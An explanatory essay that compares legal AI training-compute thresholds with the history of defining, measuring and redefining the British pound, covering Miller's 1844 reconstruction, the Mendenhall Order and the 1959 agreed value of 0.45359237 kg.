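# Legal compute thresholds and the history of the pound: defining, counting and resetting a limit in AI law

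## Units, standards and legal limits

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. Typical duties are to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities and guard it against theft. A threshold does not usually ban the models above it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 United States executive order set one of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds the value.

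To tell whether a model exceeds a limit such as 10²⁵ operations, somebody has to define what one operation is, which operations belong to the model and how to count them. Weights and measures have long posed the same difficulty. Parliament once defined the British pound (the weight, not the currency) by a single platinum cylinder, and later replaced the cylinder with an exact fraction of a kilogram. Comparing the pound with the compute threshold helps show what a law must specify besides the number.

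### A weight limit for lorries

*HGV maximum weights* (2010), a government summary of the regulations, gives 44,000 kg as the maximum loaded weight in Great Britain for a lorry with six axles that meets certain conditions on its axles, suspension and engine. Enforcing this rule involves four separate things. The unit is the kilogram. The standard is whatever the law ties the kilogram to, which until recently was a metal cylinder in a vault in Paris. The measurement is the reading an examiner takes when the lorry crosses a weighbridge. The limit is 44,000 kg.

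ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as "a number and a reference". The reference is often a unit, an amount adopted by convention and used to compare other amounts of the same kind. It can also be a procedure. Steel's hardness on the Rockwell scale, for example, is the result of a prescribed test with a prescribed load, and a different test would give a different number. A count of operations is similar, since the total depends on the counting rules.

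"Standard" can mean a document, such as a technical specification, or a thing that people measure against. The vocabulary from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) uses *measurement standard* only in the second sense, and requires the standard to have a stated value and uncertainty. One of its examples is a 1 kg mass with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms (millionths of a gram). For legal purposes, it helps to use "standard" more narrowly, for the object, number or procedure to which the law ties a unit. An object made to match the standard and used in its place is a copy.

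The standard can drift, meaning that it changes physically. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram. *Kilogram*, an account by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that over about a century most of the prototype's official copies gained mass relative to it, by around 50 micrograms on average. Comparing the cylinders could not show whether the copies had grown heavier or the prototype lighter, and NIST thinks it was probably some of both. Whatever happened to the prototype, its mass was still exactly 1 kg by definition. For a 44,000 kg lorry, a difference of 50 micrograms per kilogram comes to only 2.2 grams.

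Measurement error is a much larger problem. JCGM's *measurement error* defines it as the measured value minus a reference value, and British examiners work to published limits on it. Under the *Consolidated code of practice* for enforcement weighing, the reading for a lorry rolling slowly over an axle weigher is accurate to within 150 kg per axle. For a six-axle lorry, that is 900 kg either way, some 400,000 times the 2.2 grams. Even this accuracy depends on following a procedure. The equipment must have been tested within the past six months, and the concrete on either side of the weighing beam must be level to within 3 mm for the nearest 8 metres. The driver must not brake, accelerate or change gear, and if the speed wavers, the examiner discards the reading and starts again. The figure of 44,000 kg includes none of these details, though whether a particular lorry passes may depend on them.

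The limit, finally, can fail to do its job even when the kilogram is stable and every weighbridge reads true. Weight limits exist to protect roads and bridges, to keep vehicles safe and to stop overloaded operators from undercutting the rest. But highway engineers assume that road wear rises with the fourth power of the weight on each axle, so that 10% more weight on an axle means 46% more wear, and double the weight means 16 times the wear. Gross weight is therefore only a proxy for damage. Take a 40-tonne lorry on five axles and a 44-tonne lorry on six, and suppose that each spreads its load evenly:

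- five axles at 8 tonnes: 5 × 8⁴ = 20,480
- six axles at 7.33 tonnes: 6 × 7.33⁴ ≈ 17,350

A flat limit of 40 tonnes would ban the heavier lorry and allow the lighter one, even though the heavier one does about 15% less damage to the road surface.

### Operations, speeds and powers of ten

Training an AI model means exposing it to large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that its outputs improve. This is all done through arithmetic, and each step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is called an operation. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. An operation on these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the same abbreviation is used for the total count.

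In ISO's vocabulary, a number of entities has no physical dimension and its unit is the number one, so counting FLOP requires no metal cylinder that could gather dust or lose mass. But what counts as one operation can vary. Many chips multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which counts as one operation or two depending on the convention.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s then corresponds to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with the A100, a chip made by Nvidia, whose listed speed is 312 trillion operations per second:

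312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds in a week ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At that speed, about 53,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, or roughly 1,000 chips in a year. Real training runs are slower because chips seldom sustain their listed speed.

A rule can limit the total computation used in training, the speed of processing, or both. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speeds above a set rate. One sets the maximum speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A machine running at that rate would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the maximum total. The other allows 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which reduces the time to 116 days. A speed limit therefore delays large training runs, whereas a limit on the total applies at any speed.

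The AI Act and the 2023 order set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Estimates usually cover only pre-training, the long run on broad data that gives a model its general abilities. Laws differ on whether the total includes later stages such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour).

The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The American one was 10²⁶, which some documents write as 1e26. That is ten times as much, though the two look similar in this notation. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the European threshold and half the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million. They assumed a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and left out staff and all computing beyond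 pre-training.

### Why lawmakers count training operations

Developers plan large training runs and can estimate the total compute before they begin, so a regulator can attach duties to a model before anyone uses it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable and cost more to train, so a high threshold covers the most powerful models and mostly leaves out small firms and university laboratories.

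Compute is still a proxy for risk, and a less direct one than gross weight is for road wear. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss (the amount of error in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and they conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They still support compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour well-executed compute thresholds, some would avoid them altogether, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. Bommasani and colleagues are in the last group.

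The comparison with lorries suggests why laws still use compute despite these objections. An examiner who doubts that a lorry's gross weight is enough information can measure the weight on each axle at the same weighbridge. For an AI model, the more direct measure is a test of what it can do, but nobody can run that test until the model exists. A law that requires precautions during training has to rely on something known earlier.

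A compute threshold has the same four parts as the lorry limit, but they are not equally well developed.

| Part | Six-axle lorry | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | kilogram | one operation |
| Standard | a fixed constant of physics; formerly a metal cylinder | no single agreed counterpart; a rule on what to count comes nearest |
| Measurement | an examiner's weighbridge reading | usually the developer's own estimate |
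| Limit | 44,000 kg | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations |

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standardised method for measuring training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues thought that fairly authoritative methods did exist. These views are compatible because engineers have good ways to estimate a total once somebody has said what to count, and the dispute is largely over what to count. Heim and Koessler did not think the exact method critical, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. That argument is persuasive for a model far above the threshold, but for a model just below it, a modest difference in method can decide whether the duties apply at all. Bommasani and colleagues warn that without substantial agreement on how to measure a quantity, putting a law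 into practice may stall while the parties argue.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to check them.

A legal limit can fail even if training operations are counted perfectly. The threshold is fixed, but the largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, so a number that once singled out a handful of models will eventually cover many more. The threshold can also miss computation that matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that every existing threshold regime measures training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it.

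### Redefining a unit and resetting a limit

British law has changed both the kilogram and the lorry limit since 2000, and the two changes were of different kinds.

Until 13 June 2020, the Weights and Measures Act defined the kilogram by the cylinder in Paris. The *Weights and Measures Act 1985 (Definitions of “Metre” and “Kilogram”) (Amendment) Order* (2020) then tied it to the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, which it fixes at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The order's explanatory note states that the value of the unit does not change. Hansard's *Draft Weights and Measures Act 1985 (Definitions of “Metre” and “Kilogram”) (Amendment)* (2020) records that Paul Scully, the minister responsible, told a committee of MPs that a kilogram would weigh the same as before and businesses would need to do nothing. The government prepared no impact assessment because it expected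 no significant impact. This was a redefinition, in which the law changed what the unit is tied to but kept its size as nearly the same as possible, so a lorry within its legal weight limit on 12 June was still within it on 13 June.

From 1 February 2001, regulations allowed six-axle lorries with low-emission engines to run at up to 44 tonnes in general use. In an answer published by the UK Parliament, a minister said these lorries would considerably reduce lorry mileage and wear the roads less than the existing 40-tonne lorries on five axles. The change was a reset because it deliberately altered the limit, and therefore which lorries could lawfully be on the road, while the kilogram stayed the same.

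In practice, a reset differs from a good redefinition in that it changes somebody's legal position. Because a good redefinition does not, it can be treated as a technical matter. A reset needs policy reasons, such as fewer journeys or less damage, because it changes who is within the limit.

A change in what is counted can alter a legal limit even if its number and unit stay the same. If the lorry regulations kept the figure of 44,000 kg but excluded the weight of the fuel, heavier lorries would become lawful. Compute thresholds are more easily altered in this way than weight limits, because the quantity depends so heavily on rules about what to count. A regulator that had counted only the final training run might decide to include the developer's earlier test runs. A company with a model just under 10²⁵ operations could then have new legal duties, although the number in the law had not changed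 and the model had not been trained any further.

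## The pound defined by a platinum cylinder, and its disagreements

From 1855 until the 1960s, British law defined the pound as the weight of one platinum cylinder, about 34 mm high and 29 mm across, marked "PS 1844 1 lb". Parliament had earlier chosen a different weight as the single standard, because existing "one pound" weights disagreed with each other. A fire destroyed that standard, and the legal method for restoring it was too inaccurate to use, so Parliament adopted the cylinder. Scientists later obtained different values for the cylinder in kilograms, and it is hard to tell whether the cylinder had changed or only the measurements.

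William Hallowes Miller, a professor of mineralogy at Cambridge, was in charge of constructing the cylinder. His *On the Construction of the New Imperial Standard Pound* (1856) traces the earlier history of the pound and records the weighings used to establish the new one.

### From grains of wheat to one brass weight

A medieval statute of Henry III defined the English pound by wheat. A penny had to weigh as much as 32 grains of wheat, 20 pence made an ounce, and 12 ounces made a pound. Miller found two ways to read this. Well-preserved pennies of the period weigh about 22.5 troy grains each (a troy grain is about 65 mg), and 240 of them make a pound of 5,400 troy grains. But people usually counted 4 grains of wheat as 3 troy grains, which would make the penny 24 troy grains and the pound 5,760. The two readings differ by nearly 7%.

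By the reign of Elizabeth I, the Exchequer kept sets of metal weights that officials treated as standards. There were two kinds of pound. The troy pound, of 12 ounces, served for coin and precious metals, and the avoirdupois pound, of 16 ounces, for ordinary goods. The Royal Society's *Transactions* for 1742 and 1743 give the results of weighing the Exchequer's avoirdupois weights against its troy ones:

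| Elizabethan weight | Troy grains | Grains per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lb, bell-shaped | 7,002 | 7,002 |
| 1 lb, flat | 6,999.5 | 6,999.5 |
| 7 lb, bell-shaped | 49,005 | 7,000.7 |
| 14 lb, bell-shaped | 97,973.25 | 6,998.1 |

The heaviest of these pounds exceeds the lightest by 3.9 grains (about 250 mg, or 1 part in 1,800). No statute had established the avoirdupois pound, so the law gave no basis for calling any one of the weights correct.

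In 1758, a House of Commons committee proposed that a single troy pound should become the standard for all other weights. The Mint's assay master, Mr Harris, adjusted three new brass troy pounds to the average of many comparisons with the old Exchequer weights, and one went to the Clerk of the House of Commons. A bill to give this weight legal force lapsed in 1760, when George II died and Parliament was then dissolved. The weight stayed in the Clerk's custody for another 64 years before it became the standard.

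The Act of 1824 made this brass weight the "Imperial Standard Troy Pound" and the only standard from which all other weights derived. It divided the troy pound into 5,760 grains and declared that 7,000 such grains made an avoirdupois pound, the pound that shopkeepers used. Commissioners had advised Parliament that the avoirdupois pound in general use was so close to 7,000 grains that the law could adopt the round number. The disagreement among the Elizabethan weights therefore no longer mattered in law, and nobody had to decide which of them was accurate.

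### A rule for restoring a lost pound

Parliament foresaw that the brass weight might be lost or damaged, and the 1824 Act included a rule for replacing it. The Act declared that a cubic inch of distilled water weighed 252.458 grains, when weighed in air with brass weights at 62 °F and with the barometer at 30 inches. Anyone who needed to restore the troy pound could calculate the volume of water that would weigh the same:

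5,760 ÷ 252.458 ≈ 22.816 cubic inches

A new weight that balanced this much water under the stated conditions would be the new troy pound. Water is available everywhere, so people could in principle restore the pound even if every metal weight in the country were lost.

The figure of 252.458 came from experiments on three brass solids: a cube, a cylinder and a sphere. Sir George Shuckburgh weighed each in air and in water in 1797, and Captain Henry Kater measured them in 1821 to find their volumes. A solid appears lighter in water by the weight of the water it displaces, so dividing that difference by the solid's volume gives the density of water. After correction to a vacuum, the cube and the sphere both gave 252.741 grains per cubic inch, but the cylinder gave 252.685. The difference of 1 part in 4,500 would come to more than a grain on a troy pound, even though the same two investigators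 produced all three results.

The standard troy pound was lost in October 1834, when fire destroyed the Houses of Parliament. In 1838 the government appointed commissioners to consider how to restore the standards of weight and length. Their 1841 report advised against following the 1824 rule, which relied on the weight of water. The best English, French, Austrian, Swedish and Russian determinations of that weight differed by up to 1 part in 1,200, whereas a good balance could compare two metal weights to within 1 part in 1,000,000.

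Miller thought the Russian measurements were probably the most accurate. He calculated that, if so, a troy pound made under the 1824 rule would differ from the old one by 2.829 grains, or about 183 mg. Metal copies of the lost weight could recover it to within 0.001 grain, or 0.065 mg, so the water method's error would be at least 2,829 times as large.

The commissioners concluded that carefully compared copies would always restore a standard more securely than experiments on "natural constants". This was reasonable at the time, since the rule required measurements that nobody could yet make accurately enough, but it did not hold for ever. The kilogram is now defined by the Planck constant, which became practical only once experiments were accurate enough. Basing a unit on nature removes the danger of losing the standard, but the law then depends on how well people can carry out the experiment.

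### Rebuilding the pound from its copies

The surviving copies included brass ones for the Exchequer, the Mint, London, Edinburgh and Dublin, which Kater had compared with the original in about 1824. Others belonged to the astronomer Heinrich Christian Schumacher in Altona, near Hamburg. In *A Comparison of the Late Imperial Standard Troy Pound Weight* (1836), Schumacher explains that he had asked Kater for an accurate copy to compare his own country's weights with the English pound. In 1829, a Captain von Nehus weighed Schumacher's platinum copy against the original 300 times and the Royal Society's platinum copy 140 times. Five years later the original was gone, and these weighings became the best evidence of what it had weighed.

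In 1844, Miller gathered the copies and compared them with each other. With a pound in each pan of his balance, a single comparison had a probable error of 0.00056 grain, less than 1 part in 12 million. (Half of all random errors should be smaller than the probable error.) He swapped the weights between the pans and repeated the weighing to cancel any inequality between the two arms of the balance.

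The brass copies no longer agreed with Kater's results. The table gives their excess over the lost standard in grains:

| Brass copy | 1824 | 1844 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchequer | +0.0010 | +0.0099 | 0.0089 |
| London | +0.0005 | +0.0151 | 0.0146 |
| Edinburgh | −0.0015 | +0.0206 | 0.0221 |
| Dublin | +0.0022 | +0.0248 | 0.0226 |

The original no longer existed in 1844, so Miller had to calculate the later figures from the two platinum copies, assuming that these had not changed. He had good reasons to assume this, since the difference between them was almost the same in 1829 (0.00515 grain) and 1845 (0.00534 grain). The brass copies had gained different amounts, and the Exchequer and London weights, which had stayed brighter, had gained the least. Miller concluded that the brass had probably oxidised. The original, made in 1758, would already have had a protective layer of oxide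 by the time Kater weighed it.

Another of Schumacher's brass copies, which Miller called K, showed how several causes could affect the same reading. When Miller took it out of its box, he found a fragment of wood like coarse sawdust stuck to the underside, so firmly that a feather would not brush it off. K had at first been about 0.006 grain heavier than the original. By 1829 the excess was 0.034 grain, and in 1844, with the wood removed, it was 0.028. Miller could account for these figures if the wood weighed 0.014 grain:

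- 1829: 0.006 (original excess) + 0.014 (wood) + 0.014 (oxide) = 0.034
- 1844: 0.034 − 0.014 (wood removed) + 0.008 (further oxide) = 0.028

The apparent loss of 0.006 grain therefore hid a real gain by the brass. Miller chose the weight of the wood to fit the other figures, so this is a plausible reconstruction rather than a measurement.

In the end he relied only on the two platinum copies. When he averaged the evidence from all the copies, treating their disagreements as ordinary errors, the lost standard came out only 0.0013 grain (0.08 mg) heavier than from the platinum copies alone.

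Air buoyancy caused a larger difficulty. Air slightly supports any object in it, and it supports a bulky object more than a compact one. A brass weight takes up more than twice as much space as a platinum weight of the same mass. To work out how much a platinum pound should weigh in a vacuum, Miller needed to know the volume of the lost brass one, but nobody had measured it. Two of the surviving brass troy pounds were 7.99 and 8.23 times as dense as water. Depending on which of them the original resembled, it would have displaced between 0.845 and 0.870 grain of air. That 0.025-grain range is about 25 times the 0.001 grain to which Miller could recover the original's weight in air. He could therefore reproduce its weight in air much more accurately than its mass.

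### The Acts of 1855 and 1878

The commissioners had also recommended that the new standard be an avoirdupois pound, because most people had never used troy weight. Miller's cylinder therefore weighed 7,000 grains, and he made four platinum copies of it.

The 1855 Act repealed the water rule and made the cylinder "the only Standard Measure of Weight". The Act also reversed the order of the definitions. Before the fire, a brass troy pound had defined the grain, and the avoirdupois pound had been 7,000 grains. Under the Act, a grain was 1/7,000 of the platinum avoirdupois pound, and the troy pound was 5,760 grains.

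The cylinder stayed at the Exchequer, while the copies went to four other places. One of them was built into the new Palace of Westminster. Miller published how far each copy differed from the cylinder in a vacuum:

| Copy | Place | Difference in grains | Difference in mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Royal Mint | +0.00051 | +0.03 |
| No. 2 | Royal Society | −0.00089 | −0.06 |
| No. 3 | Royal Observatory, Greenwich | −0.00178 | −0.12 |
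| No. 4 | Palace of Westminster | −0.00314 | −0.20 |

If the cylinder was lost or damaged, the Treasury could restore it "by Reference to or Adoption of" any of the copies. Referring to a copy allowed for a correction from Miller's table, whereas adopting copy No. 4 uncorrected would have made the legal pound 0.2 mg lighter. That difference was too small to matter in a shop, but it is close to the size of the later disagreement over the pound's value in kilograms.

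Whiteley, in *The Law Relating to Weights, Measures, and Weighing Machines* (1879), a barrister's guide to the Act of 1878, sets out how Parliament then arranged for checking the standards. At the top was the cylinder, now in the custody of the Board of Trade. Below it came the four existing "parliamentary copies" and a fifth that the Board had to make. The Board also kept working standards for checking the local standards, which inspectors used in turn to check traders' weights. The Act required comparisons at regular intervals:

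- the parliamentary copies with each other every ten years
- the parliamentary copies with the cylinder every twenty years
- the Board's working standards with its own parliamentary copy at least every five years

The copy inside the walls at Westminster was exempt from the first two. Whiteley explains that the fifth copy was for the Board's everyday use, to save the cylinder from gradual wear. Weighing the cylinder less often reduced wear but also left fewer chances to notice if it had changed.

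The 1878 Act also specified that the pound was the cylinder's weight "in vacuo", which earlier statutes had not done. Miller's calculation for a brass commercial pound with the same density as the lost standard shows how much this mattered. The brass pound and the platinum cylinder have the same mass, but in ordinary air the cylinder appears heavier by 0.634 grain, or about 41 mg, because it displaces less air. This difference is 1 part in 11,000, about 200 times the difference between the cylinder and its least accurate copy.

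The cylinder no longer defines the pound, but the *Weights and Measures Act 1985* (1985) still describes it as the United Kingdom primary standard of the pound. The Act also gives its dimensions, its rounded edges and the position of its groove.

### Three values in kilograms

The cylinder was the pound by definition, so only a comparison with something else could reveal a change in its mass. The most important comparisons were with the kilogram.

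Miller made the first of them. The French standard was a platinum cylinder called the Kilogramme des Archives, and it weighed rather more than two pounds. Two pounds are 14,000 grains, so Miller needed extra platinum weights of about 1,432 grains to make up the difference. He found their value by comparing several of them together against the new pound. He then worked in three steps:

1. A platinum kilogram of his own balanced two pounds and the extra weights, less a small correction: 14,000 + 1,432.33627 − 0.01165 = 15,432.32462 grains.
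2. The Kilogramme des Archives was 0.02412 grain heavier than this, at 15,432.34874 grains.
3. A pound of 7,000 grains was therefore 7,000 ÷ 15,432.34874 = 0.4535926525 kg.

*Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (Judson, 1976) dates this comparison to 1844, the year marked on the cylinder, but Miller's weighings for it continued until March 1846. An 1883 comparison with the newer International Prototype Kilogram gave a lower figure, which Britain later rounded.

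| Value | Pound in kilograms | Change from the row above | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844, rounded | 0.45359265 | – | – |
| 1883 | 0.4535924277 | −0.222 mg | 1 part in 2 million |
| British rounded value | 0.45359243 | +0.0023 mg | 1 part in 200 million |

For a 44-tonne lorry, the larger change amounts to about 22 grams.

The smaller change came entirely from rounding, with no new weighing. Its date is less certain. Judson says that Britain officially adopted the rounded value in 1889, but he does not name the legal instrument. An Order in Council of May 1898 is more likely to have given the figure legal force, though officials may have begun using it earlier. The United States, which had tied its pound to the kilogram in 1893, used the unrounded figure until 1959. The two countries' legal pounds therefore differed by 0.0023 mg, although both figures came from the same experiment.

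The change of 0.222 mg between 1844 and 1883 is much harder to explain. Rounding contributed almost nothing, because dropping the last two digits of Miller's result altered it by only 0.0025 mg. That leaves error in the weighings, a difference between the two kilograms, and a real change in the pound.

Random error in Miller's weighings was probably too small to explain the change. He put the probable error of his kilogram value at 0.000224 grain, equivalent to about 0.007 mg on the pound, and the change is more than 30 times as large. But Miller warned that some errors shift every result in the same direction, so repeating the weighing does not reduce them. When he warmed a brass kilogram from 5 °C to 16 °C and returned it to a cold balance case, the air currents around it made it appear about 5 mg lighter. Some of his small weights contained material that absorbed moisture, which led him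 to reject one series of weighings.

Miller's other results give a better idea of the possible error. He calculated the mass of the Kilogramme des Archives in several ways, using different intermediate weights and some earlier comparisons by other people, and got results from 15,432.3466 to 15,432.3575 grains. The 1883 value of the pound corresponds to a kilogram of 15,432.3564 grains, which is within this range but near the top. Most of Miller's results, including the one he trusted most, were lower. Measurement error could therefore account for the whole change, though nothing proves that it did.

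The two kilograms may also have differed. To explain the whole disagreement, the international prototype would have to be about 0.5 mg heavier than the Kilogramme des Archives. Judson reports that its makers selected it because it agreed more closely with the old kilogram than any other new cylinder did, which makes so large a difference less likely. But the old kilogram's mass may have changed. Earlier comparisons suggested to Miller that it had become 0.57 mg lighter between 1835 and 1837. He doubted that such a carefully kept weight could have lost that much metal in two years, and suggested that somebody had wiped dust off it.

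Finally, the pound may have lost mass. Platinum resists corrosion, but careless handling can still affect it. Schumacher's platinum kilogram lost between 1.1 and 1.7 mg when a mechanic washed it, depending on whose weighings one accepts. The pound could therefore have lost 0.2 mg over four decades, but the two values in kilograms do not prove that it did, because the reference kilogram and the weighing procedure had also changed.

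The law did not specify the cause. The 1878 Act included a table of metric equivalents, but the cylinder still defined the pound. When Britain replaced the conversion figure, it changed the legal number of pounds in a kilogram without changing the pound itself.

### Which of two standards has moved?

The yard had a similar problem, though its cause later became clearer. The 1834 fire had also destroyed the standard yard, and a bronze bar replaced it in 1855. Britain gave the United States two copies of the new yard, which arrived in 1856. One of them, Bronze Yard No. 11, had the same form and material as the British bar.

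American officials first compared No. 11 with the brass scale they had been using as their standard, and found that the American yard was 0.00087 inch longer than the British one. They adopted the new bars because these were much better made, and could do so without finding out whether the older scale had changed.

The Americans took both bars back to England for comparison with the imperial yard in 1876 and again in 1888. Judson reports that No. 11 had changed relative to the British bar, and that it was not reasonable to put this down entirely to No. 11. The officials began to suspect the British standard itself. But, as with the kilogram prototype and its copies, a comparison gives only the difference between the two, so

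change in the difference = change in No. 11 − change in the imperial yard

Comparing two bars shows how the difference between their lengths has changed, but not how much each bar has changed. Suppose No. 11 appears to have grown by 10 millionths of an inch relative to the imperial yard. No. 11 may have grown by 10, the imperial yard may have shrunk by 10, or No. 11 may have grown by 4 while the imperial yard shrank by 6. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the bars were stable, because two bars of the same bronze might shrink together. More careful measurement makes the difference more accurate but does not show how much of it came from each bar.

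A third standard can help, particularly one made of a different material. If two standards keep the same difference from each other while both change relative to the third, the third has probably changed. Miller used this reasoning when he trusted the two platinum pounds. He could not rely on the majority, because there were more brass copies than platinum ones and most of the brass had changed in the same direction. He also needed a physical explanation, and the tarnish on the brass provided one.

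For the yard, the third standard was the metre, which replaced a bronze bar as the basis of the American yard in 1893. The British yard was eventually about 0.00013 inch shorter than the American one, and Judson writes that the imperial bar had been shortening by measurable amounts.

Similar evidence for the pound would require repeated weighings over many years, against the same kilogram and with the same corrections for air. The parliamentary copies could then help identify what had changed. If the cylinder became lighter relative to the kilogram and all the copies, while their masses stayed the same relative to each other, the most likely cause would be wear on the cylinder. If the cylinder and the copies all seemed to lose the same amount relative to the kilogram, the first things to check would be the kilogram and the corrections.

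## The pound redefined as a fixed fraction of a kilogram

In 1893 the United States stopped using a metal pound as its standard and defined the pound as a fraction of a kilogram. Britain did the same 70 years later. The law fixes the ratio between the two units, so one cannot drift relative to the other. But the pound is only as stable as the kilogram, which was defined by a metal cylinder until 2019.

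### Why the United States gave up its British standards

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set standards for weights and measures, but by 1893 Congress had hardly used it. In 1828 it had adopted a brass troy pound for the Mint. In 1866 it legalized metric units, with a table of equivalents that equated a kilogram with 2.2046 pounds.

The Mint's pound was a copy of the brass standard that Britain later lost in the fire of 1834, and Judson explains that it was a poor one. A knob was screwed into its body, so officials could not weigh it in water to find its density, in case water leaked into the joint. Without the density, they could not correct properly for air buoyancy. Miller had the same difficulty with the lost original. The brass was also unplated and could oxidise. The bronze yards from Britain were under suspicion too, because they no longer agreed with the British bar.

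Meanwhile, the United States helped pay for the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. The bureau had supervised the production of 31 metre bars and 40 kilogram weights, which were distributed to member governments by lot. The American share included two platinum-iridium kilograms, No. 4 and No. 20. President Harrison broke the seals on No. 20 at the White House in January 1890.

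On 5 April 1893 Thomas Corwin Mendenhall, the Superintendent of Weights and Measures, announced that his office would treat the international metre and kilogram as its fundamental standards and derive the yard and the pound from them. The Secretary of the Treasury approved the announcement, now known as the Mendenhall Order. Mendenhall expected the new standards to be more stable and comparisons to be more accurate, because the International Bureau of Weights and Measures had measured how each national copy differed from the international prototype. He also thought Congress must have intended the change, since the country would otherwise gain nothing from its yearly payments to the bureau. His office already worked this way, which he said had been "practically forced upon this Office for several years". Nobody had to start using metric units, and he expected no practical effect on everyday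 weights.

A footnote to the order repeated the 1866 figure of 2.2046 pounds to the kilogram and gave 2.20462 as a more precise value. In 1894 the office refined this to 2.20462234 to match the 1883 weighing of the British pound. The table shows the mass of a pound under each figure, with the 1959 figure for comparison.

| Year | Pounds in a kilogram | Pound in kilograms | Difference from 1894 |
|---|---|---|---|
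| 1866 | 2.2046 | 0.45359702 | +4.6 mg |
| 1893 | 2.20462 | 0.45359291 | +0.48 mg |
| 1894 | 2.20462234 | 0.4535924277 | – |
| 1959 | 2.20462262 (rounded) | 0.45359237 (exact) | −0.058 mg |

Congress did not vote on any of the later figures. Mendenhall claimed to be following the 1866 Act, but his office could refine the ratio only by treating 2.2046 as a rounded number. In 1959 the government's measurement laboratory likewise described its new ratios as consistent with the 1866 ones to the accuracy Congress had used. This reading is reasonable for a conversion factor, which comes from a measurement that someone may later improve, but it would not work for a compute threshold. Lawmakers chose 10²⁵ operations as a limit, so no better measurement could show that the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵.

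### One name, two definitions

From 1893 the American pound was defined as a fraction of a kilogram, while the British pound was still defined by the platinum cylinder. This mattered more than the 0.0023 mg difference between their conversion figures, which came from rounding. If the cylinder had lost 0.1 mg, only the British pound would have become lighter, by the same amount. If the international kilogram had lost mass, only the American pound would have become lighter. In either case the published figures would still have differed by only 0.0023 mg until somebody weighed the cylinder again.

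As the British bar shrank, the gap between the British and US yards grew to nearly 4 parts in a million. As engineering became more precise, the gap caused trouble with gauge blocks, the accurately finished blocks engineers use to check the dimensions of machine parts. Judson calls the difference between the two pounds "rather annoying" as well.

In 1933, before governments had settled the length of the inch, the American Standards Association approved a value of exactly 25.4 mm for industrial conversions. Many standards bodies in other countries adopted the same value, which makes a yard 36 × 25.4 = 914.4 mm.

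### Choosing 0.45359237

After years of discussion, the directors of the national standards laboratories of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on common values of the yard and the pound for scientific and technical work. From 1 July 1959, a yard would be exactly 0.9144 metre and a pound exactly 0.45359237 kilogram. The National Bureau of Standards announced the change in the United States in *Refinement of Values for the Yard and the Pound*, which notes that the new figure for the pound is exactly divisible by 7.

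Divisibility by 7 is useful because a pound contains 7,000 grains, and 7,000 = 2³ × 5³ × 7. Dividing a decimal by 2 or 5 always gives a decimal that ends, but dividing by 7 usually gives one that repeats for ever. The three figures for the pound give these values for a grain:

- British: 453.59243 g ÷ 7,000 = 64.798918571428… mg
- American: 453.5924277 g ÷ 7,000 = 64.798918242857… mg
- agreed in 1959: 453.59237 g ÷ 7,000 = 64.79891 mg exactly

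Other units defined as a whole number of grains also get exact metric values. The troy ounce, which dealers still use to price gold, is 480 grains, or exactly 31.1034768 g.

Divisibility does not fully explain the choice, because 0.45359244 also divides by 7 and is only 0.01 mg from the old British value, whereas the chosen figure is 0.06 mg away. The new pound was lighter than both old pounds, although the new yard lay between the American and British yards. The negotiators may have believed that the cylinder had lost mass since 1883, which would have put a lower figure closer to the actual British pound. The American notice does not give a reason.

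The change reduced the pound by 0.06 mg, or 1 part in 7.6 million, which is about 6 g on a 44-tonne lorry. The National Bureau of Standards expected no effect on ordinary trade, because the change was smaller than the uncertainty of many of the reference standards it calibrated, including those it supplied to the states.

### The 1963 Act and the old cylinder

The laboratories' agreement did not change British law, which defined the pound by the cylinder for another four and a half years. During that time, British scientists could use the new figure for precise work.

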